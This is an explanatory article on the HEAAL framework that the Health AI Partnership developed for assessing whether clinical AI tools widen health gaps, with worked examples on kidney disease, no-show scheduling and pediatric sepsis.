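# Mark Sendak and the Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL) framework

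## What problem was HEAAL built to solve, and how was it made?

Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL) is a set of step-by-step procedures for hospitals and clinics to assess whether an artificial intelligence (AI) tool is likely to widen differences in health between groups of patients. The Health AI Partnership (HAIP), a collaborative of US health systems and partner organisations, published it in May 2024. It is meant for the people in a health system who decide which AI tools to buy or build, how staff will work with them and when to switch them off. An AI tool in this sense includes the people who act on its output, so a sepsis alert consists of both the software that estimates a patient's risk from the medical record and the nurses and doctors who have to respond to the warning.

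The framework starts from a broad definition of health equity. *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* (Kim, Hasan, et al., 2024) defines it as everyone reaching the best health they can, regardless of race or ethnicity, income and social position, disability, gender identity, sexual orientation, where they live, the language they prefer to speak, or any other factor that could keep them from good care. Federal civil rights law covers fewer characteristics, so a tool that serves poor or rural patients badly could fall short of HEAAL's definition of equity without breaking any discrimination statute.

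### Mark Sendak and the Health AI Partnership

Mark Sendak is the last author of the HEAAL paper, a position that usually goes to the senior member of a medical research team. He has a mathematics degree from UCLA and degrees in medicine and public policy from Duke, according to *Mark Sendak, MD, MPP*, a profile from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal health IT office. He then spent nearly 11 years at Duke, according to PMWC, a precision-medicine conference that lists him as a speaker. Most of his published work comes from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI), the unit of Duke Health that builds and deploys clinical AI. His teams there made tools for managing chronic disease and detecting when hospital patients were getting worse. He now runs Vega Health, which he co-founded, and still co-leads HAIP. He also sits on the committee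 that advises ONC, for a term that ends in December 2026.

Many people besides Sendak worked on HEAAL. Jee Young Kim of DIHI is the first author, and the co-authors include Katherine Kellogg of MIT's Sloan School of Management, hospital physician Sara Murray of the University of California San Francisco (UCSF), computer scientists Harini Suresh and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, two lawyers from DLA Piper, and Alexandra Valladares, a community representative from Durham, North Carolina.

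HAIP began in April 2022 with funding from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Health AI Partnership (HAIP) Inaugural Workshop*. It aimed to give health systems practical, current guidance on adopting AI. *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Kim, Boag and colleagues, 2023) lists 11 founding healthcare organisations. Six were large academic systems, including Duke Health, Michigan Medicine and UCSF Health. The others were Kaiser Permanente, the Mayo Clinic, a Medicaid health plan, and two non-profits, OCHIN and the Parkland Center for Clinical Innovation (PCCI), which supply technology to safety-net providers (clinics and hospitals that mainly serve patients with low incomes or little insurance). The members were therefore mostly large institutions, and small clinics took part mostly through OCHIN and PCCI.

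HAIP also kept commercial developers out. *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* (Sendak, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 groups that work on AI in healthcare and marked only HAIP as having no industry participation. HAIP's own leaders made this comparison with their rivals, but the result fits how they later ran the workshop.

### Told to avoid bias, but not how

Researchers had already described many ways a clinical model can fail some patients. The training data may include too few of those patients. The outcome label, meaning the recorded event that a model learns to predict, may reflect unequal care. If doctors often miss a disease in one group, for example, the disease will look rare in that group's records. A model can also learn a shortcut, which is a feature of the data that accompanies a diagnosis but has nothing to do with the illness. Kim and colleagues could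 not find in this literature a full set of tasks that a health system's leaders could carry out themselves, starting when a tool is first proposed.

When a hospital adopts a new drug or device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence, and the hospital has pharmacists or a purchasing committee with established routines. Algorithms may not get the same checks, which leaves more of the evaluation to hospitals. Kim, Boag and colleagues point out that many algorithms used in care may fall outside the FDA's authority, that buyers know much less than sellers about how a product performs, and that few hospitals outside the largest research centres employ anyone able to evaluate one. They compare the situation to antibiotics, where nearly 75 years passed between when Alexander Fleming identified resistance as a danger and when formal controls were introduced.

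To learn what health systems were doing, the same team interviewed 89 people between April 2022 and January 2023. Seventy worked at HAIP's member sites: 34 in technical jobs, 19 in operations, 12 in clinical roles and five in regulatory ones. The other 19 worked elsewhere and included ten specialists in bias and three in ethics. Each interview lasted about an hour and covered the adoption of an AI tool, from choosing a problem to looking after the installed product. From the transcripts, the team identified eight decision points that recur in every adoption, which later became the basic structure of HEAAL.

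The interviews produced no method for assessing equity. Health system leaders told the team that they struggled to identify and measure an AI tool's likely effect on health gaps, and the 13 ethics and bias experts did not agree on a best approach either. Their lack of agreement is limited evidence of a real dispute, because the researchers interviewed nearly everyone separately, about AI adoption as a whole, and the experts had no chance to settle the question together. Still, hospitals had no accepted way to do an equity assessment in 2022.

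### The law in 2022, and in late 2026

Hospitals also had legal reasons to want a method. In August 2022 California's Attorney General wrote to hospital chief executives across the state to ask how they dealt with bias in commercial AI tools. A few weeks earlier the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had proposed a new rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes. HHS finalised the rule in April 2024, about two weeks before the HEAAL paper was published. Sendak and colleagues describe it as making health systems legally liable for discrimination that results from their use of AI.

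Section 92.210 of the HHS rule covers "patient care decision support tools", which include simple flowcharts and calculators as well as AI. According to *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, the section generally prohibits discrimination through these tools and requires reasonable efforts to identify the risky ones. A hospital reading this in 2024 knew what it must not do but had much less guidance on what counted as a reasonable effort.

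Most of the section 1557 rule is still in force in December 2026. Health systems have had to comply with the part on decision tools since May 2025, although the American College of Radiology warned that year that shifting priorities and a reorganisation at HHS had made future enforcement hard to predict. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi voided the rule's gender-identity provisions. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the remaining protections, which cover race, colour, national origin, age, disability and other aspects of sex discrimination. The notice does not withdraw the duty to look for risky tools.

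In July 2026, HHS made a change that may matter more, ending "disparate-impact" liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Under the disparate-impact doctrine, a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. HHS will now consider statistical disparities only alongside other evidence, as a sign of possible intent. Biased algorithms often cause harm that nobody intended, so the change removes much of the federal legal threat that hospitals faced in 2022. LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people, notes that the change applies only to Title VI. The text of § 92.210 is therefore unchanged, but it is unclear how strictly HHS would enforce section 1557 against a hospital over an unintended racial gap.

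The federal transparency requirement is about to end. ONC created it in a rule that, as Healthcare Dive reported at the time, required developers to disclose information such as a tool's proper use and known risks. From January 2025, developers of federally certified record software had to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool they offered. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main ones, including who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. On 26 October 2026 ONC finalised a deregulatory rule, known as HTI-5, that removes both this requirement and an accompanying duty to manage the tools' risks. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, puts the expected saving from the whole package at $1.55 billion. ONC's proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*,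 would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14, but ONC kept its plan to end the AI disclosure requirement.

The final text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, except for a few amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. It will make purchased tools harder for hospitals to assess. Some of HEAAL's procedures call for information about a model's training data, and from the new year hospitals will have to ask the vendor for it or require it in the contract.

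### The workshop of February 2023

HAIP responded to the lack of consensus by holding a workshop where people could debate real tools. On 15 February 2023, 77 people from ten health systems and four partner organisations discussed the single question of how a health system considering an AI tool can assess the tool's future effect on health inequities. The four partners were the American Medical Association, DLA Piper, the Moore Foundation and the University of California, Berkeley. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation counts seven partners, adding the design consultancy IDEO.org, another foundation and *PLOS Digital Health*, the journal that later published both the framework and the account of the workshop.

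The organisers set four norms to encourage frank discussion. Participants could share the lessons afterwards but could not attribute remarks to any person or organisation. They were to assume that no one yet knew a correct approach. They were to respect one another and show gratitude to the teams presenting their work, and could criticise those teams' tools only constructively. HAIP also did not invite regulators, journalists or AI software vendors.

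Meeting privately was understandable. A hospital team takes a risk when it says its model may be treating some mothers worse than others, and California's Attorney General had sent his letters less than six months before. But outsiders cannot check how the discussion went or which objections were rejected. And according to Kim and colleagues, the overwhelming share of AI products in healthcare are developed externally, so the companies behind most of the tools HEAAL would have to assess had no part in the discussion.

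NewYork-Presbyterian presented a model that predicts the risk of postpartum depression, for which it had recently finished its own bias assessment. PCCI presented KnowThyPatient, which divides a patient population into segments to help planners design services. A DIHI team had written up a third case, a model that predicts sepsis in children, as a template for the other two, but did not present it. All three organisations had built their own models.

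After each presentation, the participants split into groups of up to eight, worked on the question and reported back. Experts who had not worked on the tools then responded, including a specialist in high-risk pregnancy for the depression model and an epidemiologist for the segmentation model. Finally, the presenting team responded.

Sendak and colleagues surveyed the participants after the workshop. On a scale from 1 to 5, scores averaged 4.40 for satisfaction, 4.63 for feeling safe to share experiences and 4.71 for interest in coming to another workshop. The case presenters, who had the most to lose, gave safety a 5. Only 30 of the 77 participants replied, and people who enjoyed an event are probably more willing to answer a survey about it. The scores also rate only the workshop and are not evidence that the framework works.

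### From eight clusters to five domains

Six "framework developers" mainly wrote HEAAL: a clinician, a computer scientist, a lawyer, a project manager, a scholar who studies technology in organisations, and Valladares as community representative. Each independently read two of the case studies and noted what a health system's leaders should check before using an AI tool, how they might check it and what data they would need. Three design researchers pooled the notes, and the developers sorted them into eight clusters of concerns.

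At the workshop, the design researchers collected and organised other people's ideas without adding their own. Afterwards, they used their records of the discussion to add the new points to the eight clusters. They and the developers then merged overlapping clusters, leaving six domains, each with a list of guiding questions. The developers answered those questions separately, and their combined answers became the first draft of the procedures. Data scientists at DIHI tried the draft on the sepsis model and found they were repeating similar analyses under different domains, so the team reorganised the draft to follow the eight decision points from the interview study.

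Patients had limited input into this process. Valladares was one of six developers, and the interview study grouped its participants at member sites into clinical, technical, operational and regulatory roles, with no category for patients. Valladares was, however, involved for a long stretch of the work, as she co-authored both the interview study and HEAAL.

The team dropped the sixth domain, "policy and regulation", late in development. Participants had stressed throughout that health systems must keep up with changing law. But when eight HAIP leaders reviewed the second draft, those with regulatory expertise objected that involving legal staff in some of the procedures did not amount to assessing a tool's legal position. The team concluded that it could not write legal procedures that would suit every health system, because duties vary by state and by use of AI, and they keep changing.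 The five remaining domains are accountability, fairness, fitness for purpose, reliability and validity, and transparency. Kim and colleagues advise health systems to monitor federal and local regulators themselves, suggest that someone set up a forum to summarise the rules, and leave room for adding legal procedures later.

Events over the last two years have supported that decision. A procedure written around the 31 federal disclosures would have been out of date by January 2027, and one built on disparate impact under Title VI would already be wrong. The drawback is that a hospital can complete every step of HEAAL and still need a lawyer to tell it whether it has met its obligations under section 1557 or state law.

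## What does a hospital do at each stage of an AI tool's life?

HEAAL follows the eight decision points that Kim and colleagues drew from their interviews, from choosing a problem to switching the tool off. HAIP had published general guides to all eight by May 2023, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Empowering Healthcare with Responsible AI*. HEAAL adds equity work to the same sequence, which health system leaders had found practical because it matched how they already adopt technology.

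At each decision point, the hospital works through a set of procedures, each of which is one task with detailed steps. Tags on each procedure show who must take part, what data they need and what quality they are checking. The hospital has 37 procedures for an existing tool, typically one from a vendor, and 34 for a new tool that it builds. The number at each point comes from *Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)*, a March 2024 slide presentation by Kim and Sendak. The people and data in the table come from the December 2023 preprint of the HEAAL paper by Kim and colleagues.

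| Decision point | Procedures, existing tool | Procedures, new tool | Who takes part | Data used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the problem | 2 | 2 | Strategic, operational, clinical, patient | Published research, qualitative data |
| 2. Define the tool's scope and use | 13 | 5 | Strategic, operational, clinical, technical, regulatory, patient | Past patient records, local non-health data, and an existing tool's training data |
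| 3. Set success measures | 2 | 2 | Strategic, operational, clinical | Organisational data, published research |
| 4. Design the workflow | 4 | 4 | Strategic, operational, clinical, regulatory, patient | Qualitative data |
| 5. Generate evidence of safety, efficacy and equity | 6 | 11 | Operational, clinical, technical, patient | Past and live patient records, qualitative data |
| 6. Roll out | 4 | 4 | Operational, clinical, technical, regulatory, patient | Qualitative data |
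| 7. Monitor | 3 | 3 | Operational, technical, patient | Live patient records, qualitative data |
| 8. Update or retire | 3 | 3 | Operational, clinical, technical, patient | Past and live patient records |
| Total | 37 | 34 | | |

The preprint had five procedures for designing the workflow and three for rollout, so one procedure probably moved between them during revision.

Buying a tool and building one differ most at points 2 and 5. A hospital considering a purchase can test the tool before choosing it, so it does much of the testing at point 2, while defining the tool's scope. A hospital building its own tool has no model to test at that stage, so it does this testing at point 5, when it gathers evidence.

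The totals seem to differ by three because the preprint lists three expected results at point 2 only for existing tools: assessing health gaps in the tool's training data, checking that this data represents the relevant patients, and selecting a product. A hospital that trains a model on its own records has already examined those records, and it has no product to select.

### The people and the data

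HEAAL lists eight types of participant. Strategic participants are senior leaders and heads of departments. Operational participants, such as nursing supervisors, manage the daily work. Clinical participants treat patients, and technical participants build the model and the systems it runs on. Regulatory participants include lawyers, compliance staff, the ethics board and the local governance committee, so "regulatory approval" in HEAAL can mean permission from the hospital's own committee. Patients and community representatives are another type. The last two types are individual roles. A clinical champion leads the project, and a project manager coordinates it. Both are supposed to work on the tool throughout its life, so the procedures do not list them each time.

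The table has surprising gaps. Patients take part in every stage except setting success measures, when the hospital decides how much of a health gap it will try to close. Technical staff are also missing from that stage, although the hospital is choosing the statistic they will later use to judge the model. Strategic leaders are not listed for any stage after workflow design, including the decision whether to retire the tool. A hospital can invite more people than the table requires, and it probably should in these three cases.

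The paper's text counts six types of data, but its table lists seven:

- past patient records from the hospital, which can include scans, insurance claims and heart tracings
- live patient records
- local non-health data, such as census figures
- the data that the developer used to train the model
- published research
- organisational data, such as performance targets
- qualitative data from interviews, focus groups and surveys

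Kim and Sendak's slides leave out organisational data, so that is probably the type missing from the count of six.

### The five assessment domains

Each procedure checks at least one of five qualities, which HEAAL calls assessment domains. In the example checks below, a hospital group wants to buy software that searches medical records for adults who may have undiagnosed chronic kidney disease and prompts their doctors to order tests. The software, the hospital group, its patients and all figures about them are invented.

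| Domain | Definition | A check on the kidney alert | Decision points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | People, organisations or systems answer for their actions and decisions and for the tool's outcomes | Name the person with the authority to switch the alert off | 5, 6, 8 |
| Fairness | Individuals and groups receive impartial treatment, without bias, as the hospital buys, develops, integrates and maintains the tool | Compare how many kidney patients the alert finds among Spanish speakers and English speakers | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
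| Fitness for purpose | The tool is an appropriate way to solve the problem behind its intended use | Ask clinicians and patients whether a prompt to the doctor would solve the problem | 1, 4 |
| Reliability and validity | The tool gives consistent output from the same or similar data, and accurately measures or predicts the intended outcome | See whether the alert's accuracy on old records holds up on live ones | 2, 5, 7, 8 |
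| Transparency | The hospital explains clearly and openly how people develop, integrate and maintain the tool | Tell doctors and patients which groups the alert is most likely to miss | 4, 6, 7, 8 |

The definitions paraphrase Kim and colleagues in simpler words, and the decision points come from the preprint. Fairness is a concern at six of the eight points. Monitoring lacks the accountability tag, which is odd because the paper describes accountability as including planning for continuous monitoring.

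### Choosing the problem and the tool

The hospital begins with a health problem, before it looks at any product. Staff read the published research on who gets the disease and who misses out on care. They also talk to people who know patients' experiences well, including clinicians, community members and patient navigators, who help people through the health system. By the end of this stage, the hospital should have a problem it has prioritised equitably, a preliminary picture of the health gap and a provisional list of disadvantaged groups. According to the American Medical Association (AMA), HAIP's general guides for this stage also help users work out a project's possible downstream effects and whether a technical approach is suitable.

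In the example, a navigator reports that many Spanish-speaking patients hear about their kidney disease only when they are close to needing dialysis. Staff find research describing similar delays elsewhere. The hospital's leaders put kidney disease ahead of a proposal to predict delays in the operating theatres.

Staff then check whether the gap exists in their own hospital. They get approval to use past records and find the patients whose blood tests showed poor kidney function twice, at least three months apart. Doctors had recorded a diagnosis of kidney disease for 60% of the English speakers in this group and 40% of the Spanish speakers. Staff will later judge the alert against this baseline gap of 20 percentage points. They also compare the records with census figures and find that Spanish speakers are 25% of local adults but only 15% of the patients in the records. The team flags this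 as representation bias, meaning that the data includes too few people from a group.

Before choosing AI, the hospital lists alternatives. In the example, one is a simple rule that flags every patient with diabetes or high blood pressure who is overdue for a kidney test. The rule would flag more patients than the clinics could test, so the hospital continues with the alert. A guide by Welch, Grant and Deutschman, which combines HEAAL with two other frameworks, goes further and tells teams to start with a non-AI solution if a viable one exists.

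The team also decides that the ideal outcome label would be two poor blood results at least three months apart. But the vendor had trained its model on recorded diagnoses, so the model learned to treat patients as healthy if their doctors had missed the disease. HEAAL's term for this is label choice bias. At this hospital, it would affect Spanish speakers most.

The hospital also checks the training data for two less obvious problems. Measurement bias occurs when a measurement is less accurate for some groups. For example, an older formula for kidney function gave Black patients a healthier score than other patients with the same blood result. Hidden stratification occurs when a good average for a large group hides poor results for some of the people in it. The alert might work well for Spanish speakers overall but badly for those over 75.

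The team next compares the model's performance across groups on the training data. It also decides whether the model should use data on patients' demographics and social circumstances, such as income or housing. Finally, the hospital selects the alert on the condition that the vendor retrains it on blood results. A hospital building its own alert would leave the comparison between groups, the decision about social data, and the checks for label choice, measurement and hidden stratification until it was gathering evidence.

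### Setting an objective and designing the workflow

The hospital now commits to an equity objective, which is the effect it wants the tool to have on the health gap. Kim and colleagues say that objectives should cover both health and economic outcomes. They allow objectives that range from keeping the gap at its current size to reducing it significantly, so a hospital can complete this step without promising any improvement.

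In the example, the hospital commits to cutting the diagnosis gap from 20 points to 10 within two years, without lowering the diagnosis rate for English speakers. Its economic goal is to spend less on emergency dialysis for patients whose disease staff could have found earlier.

The hospital also has to choose a fairness metric, a statistic for comparing the model's performance between groups, and write down why it chose that one. The kidney team considers two:

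- Sensitivity is the number of patients with the disease whom the alert flags, divided by all the patients with the disease.
- Positive predictive value is the number of flagged patients who have the disease, divided by all the patients whom the alert flags.

Equal sensitivity means the alert misses the same share of sick patients in both groups. Equal positive predictive value means a flag is equally likely to be correct in both. A model often cannot achieve both if the disease is more common in one group. The team chooses equal sensitivity because a missed patient may lose years of treatment, whereas a false alarm leads only to a blood test and a urine test. It allows a difference of at most five points between the groups. For a tool whose false alarms could hurt patients, the same reasoning might favour equal positive predictive value.

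Welch and colleagues advise teams to write their analysis plan at this stage, including how they will handle people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. The kidney team decides in advance to report separate results for Spanish speakers without insurance. Deciding in advance makes it harder to pick a comparison later because it makes the alert look good.

Next, the hospital designs the workflow. It asks the clinicians who will use the tool what they need, and asks members of disadvantaged groups what support would help them benefit from it. The expected results include any non-technical parts of the tool and training materials for clinicians. Participants should also agree on the equity objective, which others have already set. This is the first listed chance for patients to discuss it.

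The vendor's standard workflow sends each flagged patient a letter in English with a weekday appointment for tests. Spanish-speaking patients tell the team they would struggle to read the letter, and many cannot take a weekday morning off work. The hospital replaces the letter with a phone call in the patient's preferred language and opens its laboratory on Saturdays. Doctors ask for the prompt to appear while they are ordering tests, because they tend to dismiss warnings that interrupt them at other times. These changes don't affect the model, but they could easily determine whether the alert narrows the gap.

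### Testing on old records, then on live ones

To generate evidence, the hospital first checks that its past records are complete enough for a fair test. It then runs the alert on those records and uses the fairness metric to compare the results across groups. In the example, among patients with kidney disease, the alert finds 84% of the English speakers and 81% of the Spanish speakers. The three-point difference is within the limit.

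Past records can be tidier than the data a tool receives during normal care, so the hospital also gets approval to use live data and runs a silent trial. The alert processes each day's records, but clinicians do not see its output and patients' care does not change. Welch and colleagues advise comparing the results with those from the old records and checking that the tool still meets its fairness metrics and equity objectives.

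In the silent trial, the kidney alert's sensitivity is 83% for English speakers but only 72% for Spanish speakers. Nurses review the charts by hand and trace the gap to two clinics that serve many Spanish-speaking patients. These clinics use an outside laboratory, which sends its results as scanned documents that the software cannot read. The problem did not show up in the first test because staff had typed those results into the archive by then. The hospital arranges for the laboratory to send results electronically and repeats the trial, and sensitivity for Spanish speakers rises to 80%.

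A silent trial can test the model but provides little information about the workflow, because nobody acts on the alerts. HEAAL therefore also includes a pilot study to test the whole tool against the equity objective. Welch and colleagues recommend measuring how often staff correctly carry out the tool's recommendations and interviewing its users. In a six-month pilot at two clinics, doctors order tests after most alerts, but the Saturday laboratory is full by mid-morning, so the hospital adds a second technician. The diagnosis gap at the two clinics narrows from 20 points to 16. Because the numbers are small, the hospital treats this as a reason to proceed, not as proof that the alert works.

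### Rollout, monitoring and retirement

Before rollout, the hospital needs approval to use the tool in care and a plan for communicating with clinicians, disadvantaged patients and anyone else the tool affects. Kim and colleagues want this outreach to cover existing health gaps and the biases that users may have. Welch and colleagues add automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice without enough scrutiny. A doctor who trusts the kidney alert too much might stop considering kidney disease in patients it has not flagged. In training, the hospital therefore tells doctors that the alert misses about one in five patients with the disease. After launch, the hospital collects feedback from clinicians and from advantaged and disadvantaged patients.

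During monitoring, the hospital tracks the model's performance, the environment in which staff use it, and the health gap, because each can change while the others stay the same. A year after launch, the kidney alert is as accurate as before, with sensitivity of 82% for English speakers and 79% for Spanish speakers, so monitoring the model alone would not reveal a problem. But the diagnosis gap, which has fallen to 14 points, has stopped narrowing. When the team checks the working environment, it finds that the nurse who made the calls in Spanish left four months earlier and that the hospital has not replaced her.

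If the results miss the equity objective, the hospital updates the tool or retires it. Welch and colleagues suggest trying changes in a pilot or a silent trial first, and retiring the tool if the changes do not help. The kidney team hires two Spanish-speaking callers so that the service no longer depends on one person. By the end of the second year, the gap is 11 points, one point above the objective. The hospital keeps the alert and sets a new deadline. If the gap had stayed at 14 points despite the extra staff, the case for retiring the alert would have been stronger.

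The last decision point also covers expansion to new places. Suppose a neighbouring hospital group asks to use the same alert. Its patients speak different languages, its laboratories send results in other formats, and it may have nobody to make the phone calls. Kim and colleagues advise a fresh assessment whenever a different setting considers a tool, even if the technology is identical. The neighbour would therefore have to start by measuring its own gap.

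## Why can a fair algorithm still widen gaps in health?

HEAAL has separate procedures for assessing algorithmic fairness, meaning how evenly a model performs across patient groups, and the tool's effect on health gaps. Kim and colleagues keep them apart because a hospital can get a good result on one and a bad result on the other. They describe four combinations, shown here with simplified examples.

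| | The tool advances health equity | The tool does not advance health equity |
|---|---|---|
| **The model looks fair on past data** | It works well for a disadvantaged group, whose care improves | It works equally well for everyone, but poorer clinics cannot act on its output |
| **The model looks unfair on past data** | Its flags look wrong because doctors never diagnosed many of the sick patients | It works badly for a disadvantaged group, whose care falls further behind |

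A fair model can widen gaps in health and an unfair one can narrow them, though people usually expect the opposite. If these two cases never occurred, a hospital could test the model for fairness and skip most of HEAAL's longer review.

### Accurate predictions, worse appointments

Some clinics use software to predict which patients will miss their appointments, then book a second patient into each of those slots to avoid losing time. If both patients turn up, the clinician has to see two people in the time meant for one. Murray, Wachter and Cucina of UCSF described such a model in *Health Affairs* in January 2020. Murray later co-wrote the HEAAL paper, which uses the case as its example of a fair algorithm that worsens equity.

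The model came with the hospital's Epic record software. According to *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations* in Becker's Hospital Review, the model's inputs included ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. The UCSF team rebuilt it without any personal characteristics, but a patient who had missed earlier visits because she could not get time off work would still get a high score, and the clinic would still double-book her.

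In *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022) explain how accurate predictions can still lead to unequal care. They divide scheduling software into a part that predicts whether each patient will come and a part that finds the schedule with the least overall patient waiting, clinician idle time and overtime. Black patients in the US have missed more appointments on average, for reasons closely tied to low income, so the predictions can be accurate. But *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) points out that the most efficient schedule puts the patients most likely to be absent into overbooked slots or right after them, which makes Black patients wait longer.

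Removing inputs that correlate with race usually makes the predictions less accurate. Shanklin and colleagues prefer to keep good predictions and change the scheduling goal, for example by requiring that Black and non-Black patients have the same chance of a long wait. One of their four approaches eliminated the racial gap with accuracy comparable to the best existing systems.

UCSF also kept the predictions but changed how it used them. It launched a revised model in 12 clinics, which used the scores only for measures that would help patients. No-show rates fell by an average of 9% from the year before, though other changes during that year could explain some of the fall.

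A randomised trial at MetroHealth, a safety-net system in Cleveland that also built its no-show model in Epic, provides stronger evidence. Between January and September 2022, staff phoned a random selection of adult patients with a predicted no-show risk of at least 15%, and offered transport or a remote appointment to anyone who expected difficulty attending. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023), Black patients who received calls had a no-show rate 36% lower than Black patients who did not. The trial measured attendance, not health, but it shows that a hospital can use much the same prediction to help patients keep their appointments rather than give them worse ones.

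### Equal detection, unequal follow-up

Staffing can have a similar effect even when every clinic uses the same workflow. Suppose a model finds 80 of the 100 patients with a disease at each of two clinics. Its sensitivity is 80% at both, so it passes a fairness test. The richer clinic has enough nurses to follow up with 90% of those 80 patients, but the poorer clinic can follow up with only 40%. As a result, 72 patients get help at the richer clinic and 32 at the poorer one.

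Whether this widens a gap depends on how many patients each clinic helped before the tool was introduced. If each had been helping 30, the tool would create a gap of 40 patients, although the poorer clinic would also be doing slightly better. A hospital could reasonably keep such a tool and hire more nurses for the poorer clinic, but it would not know they were needed if it tested only the model.

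### When doctors have missed the disease

Hospital records are misleading when a disease is equally common in two groups but doctors diagnose it less often in the disadvantaged group. Kim and colleagues call this "inequitable underdiagnosis" and give peripheral artery disease (narrowed arteries, usually in the legs), chronic kidney disease and mental illness as examples. When a model correctly flags someone whose disease nobody has diagnosed, the flag counts as a mistake because the records show no diagnosis.

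In the invented example below, each group has 100 people with the disease. The model performs identically in both.

| | Well-served group | Underserved group |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Already diagnosed | 90 | 50 |
| People the model flags | 150 | 150 |
| Flagged people who have the disease | 80 | 80 |
| Flagged people with a recorded diagnosis | 72 | 40 |
| New diagnoses after testing everyone flagged | 8 | 40 |
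| Total diagnosed | 98 | 90 |

In the records, 48% of the model's flags appear correct in the well-served group and 27% in the underserved group, but the true figure is 53% in both. A hospital that rejected the model for this apparent bias would keep a diagnosis gap of 40 people. Testing everyone the model flagged would shrink the gap to 8.

Whether the model looks fair depends on the metric a hospital chooses. Its sensitivity is the same for both groups, because it finds 80% of the recorded cases in each (72 of 90 and 40 of 50). The hospital would see unfairness only if it had chosen positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct.

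The example also assumes that the model is no more likely to flag sick people with a recorded diagnosis than those without one. This may be too optimistic if the model has label choice bias, as the kidney alert did before its retraining. Such a model can learn to find people who resemble the patients doctors already diagnose. Suppose another model finds 90% of the recorded cases in each group but only 20% of the unrecorded ones. Its sensitivity would look equal when measured on the records, but it would find 83 of the 100 sick people in the well-served group and 55 in the underserved group. Testing everyone it flags would raise the number of people diagnosed to 92 and 60, and the gap would narrow only from 40 to 32.

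### When staff have recorded too much

The opposite problem, "inequitable overdiagnosis", arises when clinicians apply a label too readily to disadvantaged patients. Kim and colleagues give three examples: behavioural emergencies in hospital, which can lead staff to restrain a patient physically or with drugs; findings of child abuse or neglect, which can separate a family; and decisions that a patient is ineligible for an organ transplant.

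Suppose nurses restrain agitated Black patients more often than white patients who behave the same way. A model that learns from their records will give Black patients higher risk scores, and it may look accurate because it predicts what the nurses tend to do. Sending security guards to everyone with a high score could cause more restraints, while sending a nurse trained to calm people down could prevent them.

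Kim and colleagues favour giving this kind of support to all high-risk patients, to reduce restraints or family separations in every group. If it worked, the model's measured performance would fall, because staff would no longer restrain many of the patients it had flagged.

### The late blood tests at Duke

In 2023, the health policy podcast Tradeoffs reported that Sendak's own team had nearly built a delay in care into a model that had passed its fairness checks. Sendak and Emily Sterrett, a pediatric emergency physician, began work on the model in autumn 2019. It was meant to warn doctors early of childhood sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and DIHI later used it to test drafts of HEAAL. Sendak had just read a study in *Science* of an algorithm that used past health spending to predict patients' needs. Black patients often had less access to care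 and so spent less, which meant they had to be much sicker than white patients before the algorithm recommended extra help.

To avoid a similar mistake, the Duke team spent a month defining sepsis from vital signs and laboratory tests rather than billing data, which was easy to get but often incomplete. For the first 18 months, the team also checked after every change to the model whether it found sepsis equally well in children of different races and ethnicities.

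In autumn 2022, Ganga Moorthy, a global health fellow at Duke, showed the team her research on delays in the hospital's care. Among children later found to have sepsis, doctors had taken longer to order blood tests for Hispanic children than for white children. The delay may have been one to two hours. She suspected that doctors took white children's illnesses more seriously, or that families had to wait for interpreters.

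Delays in ordering blood tests could corrupt the outcome label. If two equally sick children arrive at noon, and doctors order blood tests for one at 12:30 and for the other at 2:30, the second child will seem to develop sepsis two hours later, because the definition of sepsis relies partly on laboratory results. If the child tested later is usually Hispanic, a model trained on enough such cases could learn that Hispanic children develop sepsis more slowly, and warn doctors later. The team's fairness checks could easily have missed this, because a late warning would look on time against a late diagnosis.

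*Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality*, a 2024 study of children with sepsis, found that the odds of death within 30 days were more than three times as high when antibiotics came at least 330 minutes after arrival. A two-hour delay could push a child past that point if the child was already waiting a long time.

The team had missed the problem for nearly three years. "I was angry with myself," Sendak told Tradeoffs. "How could we not see this?" He and his colleagues worked out how each possible cause of delay would appear in the data and tested its effect on the model. Michigan Public's *AI in medicine needs to be carefully deployed to counter bias* reports that after eight weeks they concluded that the model predicted sepsis at the same speed for all patients.

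Sendak's best guess was that Duke had treated too few children with sepsis for the model to learn the delay. That is plausible, but so few cases would also make it harder to detect a real difference in speed. The result did not reassure him, and he wondered where else the same thing was happening. He planned to bring anthropologists, sociologists, patients and community members into the work.

Moorthy found the delay by studying how doctors treated children, while the people testing the model had overlooked it. That supports HEAAL's requirement to investigate care before assessing a product, but it does not prove that HEAAL would have caught the problem. A team can interview clinicians and navigators and still not ask about the timing of blood tests.

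### Can this argument excuse a bad model?

A vendor whose model performs badly for Black patients could blame the records and say that the model will advance equity once doctors use it. The two invented disease models show why a hospital should not simply accept this. Both have equal sensitivity on the records, and if each flags 150 people per group, both have far more apparent false alarms in the underserved group. Yet one barely changes the gap, although the other nearly closes it.

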